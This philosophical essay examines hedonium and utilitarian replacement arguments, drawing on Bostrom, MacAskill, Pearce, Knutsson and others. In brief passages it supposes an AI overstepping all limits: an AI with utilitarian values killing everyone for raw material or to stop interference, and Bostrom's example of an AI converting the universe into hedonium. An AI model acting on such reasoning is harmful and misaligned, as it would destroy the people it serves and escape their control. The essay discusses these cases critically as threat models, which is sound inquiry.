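Some effective altruists think the appeal of a utilitarian future rests on a confusion between pleasure and happy lives. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, for example, switches between the number of worthwhile lives and the total amount of well-being. At present the two go together, because everything that feels pleasure has a life, with a past and usually some plans. Engineers could separate them. They might simulate a man hearing his girlfriend accept his marriage proposal, then run that moment again and again, since simulating the years that led up to it would waste computing power.

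Simulating relationships might also be wasteful. If a thousand simulated people all know one another, each needs a mental model of the 999 others, which makes 999,000 models. A thousand Robinson Crusoes on separate islands need models only of trees and rocks. Even if solitude made them somewhat less happy, the resources saved might support enough extra Crusoes to raise total happiness. The most efficient source of pleasure might even be an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, repeated an astronomical number of times. People who like the idea of a universe full of happy lives may strongly dislike that outcome.

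A hedonist could deny that pleasure can exist in such a stripped-down form. Armstrong's argument that happiness needs a rich mind and environment would support this reply, as would any theory on which consciousness requires memory or plans. But the defense of hedonism would then depend on a fact about minds that could have been otherwise. The critics compare this hedonist to someone who says that a country's GDP is what ultimately matters. That person can't answer every objection by insisting that GDP and welfare always rise together. If they agree that GDP would not be worth pursuing if it rose without welfare rising too, then they never fundamentally cared about GDP. Likewise, a hedonist who would reject the butterflies even if they did maximize pleasure has given up hedonism.

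The hedonist could say that pleasure counts only as part of something like a human life. This rules out the butterflies, but the hedonist then has to explain why the life matters if pleasure is the only good thing in it. It might also mean that the pleasures of many real animals don't count.

### Whether to trust the reaction

A committed hedonist can accept all this and say that the butterfly universe is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on simple forms of ethical hedonism, pleasure is good whenever anyone has it, even when what they enjoy is worthless. But the hedonist still has to explain why so many people recoil from such a universe.

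Perhaps people who reject hedonium are picturing the wrong thing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, thinks it foolish to sneer at optimized pleasure. He says people imagine something cold and sterile, like a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip, when the experience itself would be "something oceanic, titanic, breathtaking". According to Astral Codex Ten's review of Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom similarly urges readers not to dismiss safe wireheading by reflex. The doubts about Olds's rats support this warning, since the standard picture of wireheading may show an animal that is not enjoying itself. A better picture should make hedonium more attractive, but it would not show that nothing could be better.

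Defenders of hedonium also argue that people confuse variety with the pleasure it usually brings. Someone choosing between two piles of banknotes too far away to read might prefer the bigger pile, even though it could be all one-dollar bills and the smaller one all hundreds. Similarly, five seconds on a beach followed by five seconds at a waterfall sounds better than ten seconds on the beach, probably in part because a change of scene brings a small lift. If the two options contain equal pleasure, the total already includes that lift, so adding it again counts it twice. By the same reasoning, a lifetime of staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss should be better than an ordinary, fairly happy life.

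Double-counting is a real danger in such comparisons. But some defenders go further and try to prove that the value of a universe is the sum of the values of its experiences. They assume that any preference between two scenarios must rest on some difference between them, and that a complete description of the experiences in a scenario leaves out nothing relevant. They infer that variety can't matter, because it would be something beyond the experiences.

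The inference fails because a complete list of experiences also determines how similar they are, just as a complete list of the notes in a tune determines whether it repeats itself. Two scenarios that differ in variety therefore differ in the experiences they contain. If facts about the whole collection were excluded, the total amount of pleasure would be excluded too, since no single experience contains the total.

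Adding up pleasure also requires more than a ranking of moments. Suppose we number moments so that people always prefer to relive the higher-numbered one. Three moments could then be 1, 2 and 4, or equally well 1, 3 and 4. The best and worst moments together total 5 under either numbering, but two middling ones total 4 under the first and 6 under the second. People's preferences among single moments therefore can't settle which pair is better, because they don't fix the distances between moments. Moen's single dimension of pleasure and pain might supply those distances.

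A hedonist might instead claim that we know pleasure is good in a way that we don't know variety or discovery is good, because the goodness of pleasure is as plain to someone feeling it as the redness of red is to someone seeing it. Carlsmith calls this view "meta-ethical hedonism" and rejects it. Even if we are directly acquainted with pleasure, what we learn is how pleasure feels, and getting from that fact to a claim about what ought to be is as hard as it is with any other fact. Non-hedonists can also appeal to some special moral insight, so the hedonist has no advantage.

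For contrast, Carlsmith describes Phoebe, a physicist who has refused in writing to enter an experience machine. Her altruistic neighbor Allan kidnaps her and puts her in one, where she believes false physics, loves unconscious dolls and has more pleasure than before. Most of us think Allan has done something terrible. Carlsmith thinks the wrong lies in overriding Phoebe's will, whether or not her life gets worse. The case is therefore good evidence that people care about more than pleasure, but it gives little reason to object to making hedonium from uninhabited matter, because nobody is there to refuse.

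### Is hedonism to blame?

Utilitarians who dislike hedonium can give up hedonism and keep the rest of their theory, because utilitarianism requires promoting well-being but is compatible with different accounts of what well-being is. A pluralist who counts friendship, knowledge and achievement as parts of well-being would judge that a solitary, repeating experience of pleasure contains little of it.

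Pummer thinks pluralists have a problem of their own. A life could contain no pleasure and a great deal of pain, but also knowledge, friendship and satisfied desires. It seems plausible that once the pain reaches a certain amount, no quantity of these other goods could raise the person's well-being above some limit. Hedonism implies this automatically, but pluralists have to add it to their theory, and the obvious way is to say that well-being has a limit when there is more pain than that amount and no limit when there is less.

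Suppose the critical amount is 100 units, and two lives are identical except that one contains 99.9 units of pain and the other exactly 100. Suppose both then gain the same additional knowledge and friendship, in ever larger amounts. The first life's score can rise past a million while the second's never exceeds, say, ten, because of a tenth of a unit of pain. Pummer calls this "hypersensitivity" and finds it very hard to believe. Making the critical amount vague may not help, because on a leading theory of vagueness there is still a sharp cutoff, though its location is indeterminate. Requiring enough pleasure as well as little enough pain produces the same kind of jump.

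A pluralist could deny that the limit exists, or cap how much knowledge and friendship can add to every life, including happy ones. Both answers have drawbacks, so rejecting hedonism because of hedonium is less attractive than it first seems. But Pummer's cases all involve severe pain, and they give no direct reason to think that a universe of bliss without friends or knowledge would be best.

Changing the theory of well-being may also fail to remove the repetition. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, argues that almost every existing theory of population ethics recommends a monoculture. A world might contain varied and excellent lives, some slightly better than others. Raising every life to the level of the best one would improve that world, since some lives would get better and none would get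 worse. The improved world would have the same number of people at each level of well-being as a world of the same size that contains only copies of the best life, so the two are equally good on any theory that considers only those levels. On such a theory, the world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world, whatever well-being consists of.

A commenter on MacAskill's later replies thought a pluralist could soften this result. If good relationships require people who differ from each other, a civilisation would have to copy whole communities, or an improved Earth, rather than just one person. The commenter found that far less objectionable.

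### Giving near-copies less value

MacAskill's own solution is to change how the values of experiences combine. He imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything humans have ever felt, but very slightly less good than another moment that takes the same resources. A universe that repeated only the better moment would never contain the other, which he thinks would be a tremendous loss. He adds that most people, given an extremely long life, would want a range of wonderful experiences instead of the single best one on repeat, even if they could never get bored.

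The Saturation View turns this preference into a formula. It sorts experiences by kind, adds up the pleasure of each kind, and passes each sum through a curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off. With the curve x/(x + 1), no kind can contribute more than 1. In a simplified example with nine kinds of experience, a hedonium world might compare with a varied one as follows.

| World | Pleasure of each kind | Total pleasure | Value on the curve |
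|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium, one kind | 90 | 90 | 0.99 |
| Varied, nine kinds | 5 | 45 | 7.5 |

The hedonium world contains twice as much pleasure but has less than a seventh of the value. Doubling its pleasure again would add only about 0.005 to its value. In MacAskill's more elaborate model, each experience also counts partly towards neighboring kinds. In that model, a world with only one kind of experience can approach a value of 6, while a world with every kind can approach 9.

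He thinks a second copy of a blissful life should be worth almost as much as the first, and the curve should bend only when the numbers become enormous. He mentions 10^36 copies as a possible halfway point to the limit. If the same curve applied to Bostrom's 10^58 emulated lives, the first 10^38 would provide 99% of the maximum value, and all the rest together would add only the last 1%. A hedonist could accept this, because pleasure would still be the only good and only the rule for adding it up would change.

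The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from uniformity to variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill answers that a person who chooses a varied life also makes some of their future moments less good than they could have been, and that this is not objectionable if the life as a whole is richer. The reply depends on treating all beings as parts of one life for moral purposes, which many people will reject. The Saturation View also makes the value of a new life depend on other lives, including those of ancient Egyptians and distant aliens, if enough of them are sufficiently similar to it.

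Suffering raises a more serious problem. If near-copies of a pain also count for less and less, a world with 999 units of one kind of suffering has a disvalue of 0.999, and another 1,000 units would increase that by only 0.0005. A single faint pleasure of a new kind, worth 0.001 units, would add almost 0.001 of positive value. Creating that pleasure along with the 1,000 extra units of suffering would therefore make the world better. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem.

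MacAskill could let suffering add up without limit and apply the curve only to pleasure. But then a guaranteed, astronomical amount of suffering could be preferable to an almost certain utopia with a minuscule risk of even more suffering. He considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

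## David Pearce's alternative, and proposals to spare existing life

A shockwave that converted all reachable matter would also convert living bodies, killing whoever was alive when it arrived. For thirty years David Pearce has argued instead for a blissful future that existing species could live in. He and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to the EA Forum's *David Pearce* entry. Pearce is a negative utilitarian. Most of all, he wants to end suffering, in wild animals as well as in people, and he thinks biotechnology can do it.

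### Moving the whole scale up

Pearce doesn't expect better circumstances to make people much happier. People adapt to good and bad fortune and drift back towards a personal baseline, the hedonic set-point. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), a collection of his posts, he argues that this tendency has left humans no happier on average than their ancestors on the African savannah. But set-points differ between people, and he takes people with unusually high ones as a hint of what genes make possible. Parents could choose a high set-point for their children.

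He doesn't want everyone to feel equally good all the time, since pleasure and pain carry information. Touching a hot stove feels worse than touching a warm cup, and the difference steers the hand. Pearce would keep such differences and lift the whole range, so that life ran on what he calls gradients of bliss. He puts today's range, schematically, at −10 to +10 and imagines a future range of +70 to +100. He gives only the endpoints, but the simplest rule that fits them is to multiply today's score by 1.5 and add 85. With invented scores for four experiences, the rule gives these results:

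| Experience | Today | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a leg | −8 | 73 |
| A dull meeting | −2 | 82 |
| A good meal | +3 | 89.5 |
| Falling in love | +9 | 98.5 |

The rule keeps outcomes in the same order, so people would still avoid breaking their legs. The gaps between outcomes grow by half, which answers the common worry that such a life would lack contrast. Choices between gambles also stay the same, because the rule stretches and shifts every outcome in the same way. But comparisons with feeling nothing change. Someone at −8 has reason to want an anaesthetic, while someone at 73 would be worse off taking one.

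Pearce would keep something like boredom, because without it people would find everything fascinating and lose their critical insight (Pearce 2012, *Raw Hedonism*). Grief would also survive, as a dip in well-being that never fell below zero. He knows that many people find this disturbing, and asks whether we are entitled to make our friends suffer on our account.

### Why not stay at 100?

Hedonium would feel maximum pleasure whatever happened around it. Pearce thinks no intelligent creature could live like that. A mind that felt as wonderful in a burning house as in a safe one would have no emotional reason to leave the fire. He thinks electrical stimulation of the brain's reward circuits has the same defect, because it feels equally good whatever is happening.

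Pearce also expects natural selection to work against uniform bliss. An orgasm isn't about anything, so a creature that had one constantly would neglect whatever else it needed to do. Minds with gradients of bliss could look after themselves, and the universe, indefinitely. Pearce says utilitronium appeals to almost no one, partly because people expect that the bliss would no longer be theirs. He thinks it can inspire only a rare kind of "hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity.

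These are good reasons for a person not to live at 100, but weaker reasons not to convert a lifeless planet. Hedonium wouldn't have to fend for itself, since unfeeling machines could maintain it. Selection needs competing variants, which a careful engineer might prevent. The lack of enthusiasm is relevant to whether anyone will build hedonium, but it doesn't settle whether they should.

Pearce himself defends utilitronium up to a point. People rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it. He asks whether anyone should want a far more intense ecstasy to stop if it could last forever. He also questions whether an enduring self is a coherent idea. In one of his 2025 posts on HedWeb, he suggests that gradients of bliss may be only a transitional era, and that later eras could come "arbitrarily close to pure hedonium".

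On his scale, a civilisation that spread its time evenly between 70 and 100 would average 85. If it narrowed the range to between 99 and 100, it would average 99.5, only half a point below uniform bliss. But to distinguish as many levels as before, its members would have to notice differences a thirtieth of the size. They would also still need memories, senses and the rest of a working mind, all of which use resources that hedonium could use to produce pleasure, so a strict hedonist would still prefer hedonium.

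### Could a computer run it?

Bostrom's version of hedonium, euphoric programs running on computronium, would fail if Pearce is right about minds. His objection rests on the "binding problem", the question of why a person whose brain has about 86 billion neurons sees one scene instead of billions of separate specks. Pearce argues in his 2025 posts that ordinary digital computers can't achieve this unity. Even if someone replaced every 1 and 0 in a program with a tiny speck of experience, he thinks running the code would produce only separate specks, with no subject who experienced them all.

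Pearce suspects that brains solve the problem through quantum superposition, in which many neurons briefly share a single physical state. The obvious objection is that such states would last a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) or less, far too short a time to matter for perception. Pearce has proposed a test, but nobody has carried it out, and he himself calls the theory "crazy stuff". According to Pearce, Bostrom disagrees and takes seriously the possibility that subjects could emerge at several levels of computation.

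If Pearce is right, no one would experience the 10^58 emulated lives in Bostrom's estimate, and hedonium would have to be some other kind of matter, perhaps closer to nerve tissue. A hedonist might say that separate specks of pleasure still count, since their value doesn't depend on who feels them. That would require pleasure to exist without a mind, because Pearce holds that unbound specks don't form one ("no binding = no mind"). On his view, a digital shockwave that spared nobody would leave the reachable universe with less pleasure than Earth has now. Pearce admits that he may be wrong, and warns that people who dismiss digital suffering could be making a morally catastrophic error.

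### Replacing everyone

Pearce thinks classical utilitarianism may be more dangerous than negative utilitarianism, although philosophers usually hold the opposite view. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that negative utilitarianism implies a duty to kill everyone painlessly, because nobody would then be left to suffer. Pearce argues that once suffering had gone, a negative utilitarian would have no further duties, but a classical utilitarian would still have to turn the happy survivors into something happier. On HedWeb he similarly argues that negative utilitarianism would not oblige a future superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation. He adds that negative utilitarians have a reason to want humanity to survive until suffering has ended, since only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals.

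The comparison holds only if suffering has ended permanently. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes a near-perfect world that would still contain some mild, brief pain. He credits the case to an essay Pearce wrote in 2005. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone there, provided they died instantly and painlessly. Pearce's civilisation would therefore need a guarantee that no one would ever feel even a pinprick. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to avoid such conclusions by revising the theory to concern needs instead of pleasure and pain.

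Knutsson's main interest is in the matching objection to traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. He describes two cases:

- **Suboptimal Earth:** someone has the power to wipe out humanity, or every sentient creature on the planet, and put new beings with a greater total of well-being in their place.
- **Suboptimal Paradise:** the world already contains no suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who will have more well-being in total.

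Even a tiny improvement is enough. If the paradise would produce 1,000,000 units of well-being and its replacement 1,000,001, then killing everyone is right and leaving them alone is wrong, because under the theory an act is right only if no available alternative would produce a larger total. In the hedonium version of this case, the gain might be enormous. The philosopher Dale Jamieson discussed a similar "Replacement Argument" in 1984, but Knutsson finds that academics have barely mentioned it since, while they continue to discuss Smart's objection.

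A utilitarian can accept the conclusion and try to make it sound better. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has imagined a starry sky in which every point of light is "a blissful robot", and asks why we shouldn't step down in favor of them. He may have a peaceful, gradual succession in mind. Knutsson answers that the least objectionable killings are those that prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an animal in agony or a police officer shoots an attacker. It doesn't seem to him that creating extra happiness is a serious enough reason to kill anyone.

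Another defense is that the situation will never arise, which Knutsson finds hard to establish. An AI with utilitarian values might kill everyone to use them as raw material, to settle space sooner, or to stop them from interfering. Such a plan could go wrong and lose an astronomical amount of happiness, so he thinks a careful and peaceful approach would plausibly serve a utilitarian better. But someone might one day be confident enough in an AI to carry it out.

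Some utilitarians say that people do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating, and that would stop most people from killing anybody. Knutsson replies that this changes how people should think but not the standard of right action. It might also be best for at least one person, perhaps a president or a dictator, to be prepared to kill everyone when the stakes are large enough.

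He concludes that such arguments are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against the negative kind. In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) grants that many familiar counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to traditional utilitarianism, and looks for new ones that don't. Magnus Vinding answers in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* that the new cases have counterparts too, and that these are worse. Such counterparts remove one reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to the negative kind, but they don't make replacement any more acceptable.

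In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, Richard Ngo (2019) asked utilitarians whether they accepted the implication, and some did. One argued that only experience matters, not personal identity, and asked what would be bad about being vaporised in your sleep if a perfect copy appeared a millisecond later. This example gives less support to replacing people with hedonium than it seems to, because the copy would wake up with your memories, friends and plans, and hedonium would have none of them.

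Shulman was among those who refused. He said he wasn't a utilitarian, and that the objection from fair agreement between people greatly outweighed the utilitarian case. Vinding pointed out that pure utilitarians can't give this answer. Shulman also made an argument that they could use. He said utilitarians gain more by trading with people who hold other values than by fighting them, and so should bind themselves not to attack.

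### An island, or a galaxy

Pearce suggests a compromise that he calls "theoretically inelegant but pragmatically effective". In it, the shockwave would begin outside the region where posthumans live and convert everything beyond it, leaving an island or archipelago of minds on gradients of bliss. He expects few objections, saying that people today would most likely shrug if asked whether they would mind somebody converting a rock on the far side of the moon.

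Bostrom makes a similar proposal in *Superintelligence*, where he considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right. If hedonistic utilitarianism were the true morality, the AI might convert the accessible universe into hedonium and kill us all, since running human brains is an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom suggests keeping a small preserve, say the Milky Way, and converting the other hundred billion galaxies into hedonium (quoted in Olle Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, 2014). He is inclined to prefer this even if it isn't strictly permissible, and thinks the preference is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

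The table applies a share of one galaxy in a hundred billion to Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives. It also includes a much smaller preserve, a single star out of the 10^20 that probes might reach.

| What the preserve contains | Share of the resources | Emulated lives it could support |
|---|---|---|
| One galaxy | 10^−11 | 10^47 |
| One star | 10^−20 | 10^38 |

By comparison, about 10^11 humans have ever lived. Bostrom's figure of a hundred billion galaxies is a round number. With Ord's estimate of 20 billion galaxies within reach, the share would be five times as large.

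Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the share is irrelevant, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that seven billion people are still alive. The other galaxies will be full of hedonium whatever Bostrom decides about the Milky Way, so his choice affects only what happens here. Sparing the Milky Way might mean 10^24 thriving beings instead of 10^45 even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, Häggström argues, this would be many orders of magnitude worse than every other immoral act on Earth.

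For a total utilitarian this seems right, because the theory compares outcomes by the size of the difference between them. The share someone keeps does tell us something about them. Somebody with a trillion dollars who kept only ten would have kept the same fraction, and most people would call that generous. But if those ten dollars could have bought 10^45 happy lives, the donor's generosity would matter much less than those lives.

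The argument from fractions would be stronger if value levelled off as more lives were added. On MacAskill's curve, with the halfway point at 10^36 copies, removing 10^47 of 10^58 identical blissful lives lowers the total by about 10^−33 of the maximum. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way as a preserve, and concedes that even he might be seduced by the argument from fractions.

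*Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* defends sparing inhabited solar systems as a hedge, in case existence has some meaning beyond pleasure. That makes sense for someone who is unsure about hedonism, but a committed hedonist who is unsure only whether hedonium would feel anything needs another reason to spare us. Suppose a converted galaxy would hold a thousand times as much pleasure as a preserved one. Maximizing expected pleasure would then mean converting our galaxy too, unless the chance that hedonium feels pleasure is below one in a thousand.

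### Asking first

Emma, who is six and a half, narrates one short story about the shockwave. The stars are going out, and scientists have worked out that they are turning into happiness. Emma has been told that in ten days everyone will be happy forever, including her cat. She looks forward to eating candy for dinner and becoming a princess who trains Pokémon, and she can't understand why her mother keeps crying.

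The story never explains what the shockwave does to people. Some readers thought it would make Emma ecstatic, while others thought it would take her apart and use her atoms for something blissful that wasn't her. On the second reading, she welcomes the shockwave only because she doesn't know what it is, so her enthusiasm can't count as consent. The adults seem to understand it better, but nobody has asked for their consent.

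One reader thought a universe of optimized experience would be clearly better than one with quadrillions of people leading wonderful lives, but he still opposed converting anybody by force. He said it would violate their property rights, and that you don't get to decide what happens to other people's things just because you would use them better. Someone who holds this view can accept everything the hedonist says about value and still oppose carrying out the shockwave.

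Another reader replied that we respect property rights only because doing so usually makes lives go better, so anyone who could produce well-being directly should do that instead. The reader added that evolution gave living things, without their consent, the urge to survive and reproduce, and that it keeps billions of farm animals and very poor people in misery. On this argument, a shockwave would only replace one unchosen program with another. The reader would let existing beings refuse only if every sentient being could choose freely instead of following its programming, and if the shockwave converted any beings created later.

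The first part of the reply assumes that well-being is the whole point of having rights, which the two readers disagree about. The second part is too broad. Nobody chooses where their desires come from, including the desire for bliss, so the argument would allow anyone to override any refusal. This argument is stronger for animals, which can't give or withhold informed consent to either future.

Replacement could also be voluntary. In Ngo's discussion, Wei Dai imagined a universe inhabited only by utilitarians, who then learned how to create happier successors. If they chose to die to make room, nobody would have violated anyone's rights. One participant found this far less repugnant than the original case. Anyone who still thinks it a tragedy must object to losing those people, not only to the use of force.

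Uninhabited galaxies have no residents to consult, but more than one group may want them. A commenter on the Forum's cause-area post was happy for hedonists to convert their own share of the reachable universe, and was also open to trade. Both sides might gain a lot from trading, because hedonists have no reason to care where hedonium is located, whereas people building a civilisation may want neighbors they can talk to. Suppose each side owns 25 nearby galaxies and 25 distant ones. If the hedonists traded 20 of their nearby galaxies for the other side's 25 distant ones, they would have 55 galaxies instead of 50. The other side would have 45, all within reach of one another.

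Such a bargain appeals to a strict utilitarian only while the other side has some power to refuse. Knutsson raised this problem in Ngo's thread with the example of a leader so powerful that everyone else's wishes no longer matter tactically. Shulman answered that this gives other people a reason to stop such a person from gaining power while they still can. He thought even convinced utilitarians could help by visibly declining to seek unaccountable power and by handing power to people with less radical views.
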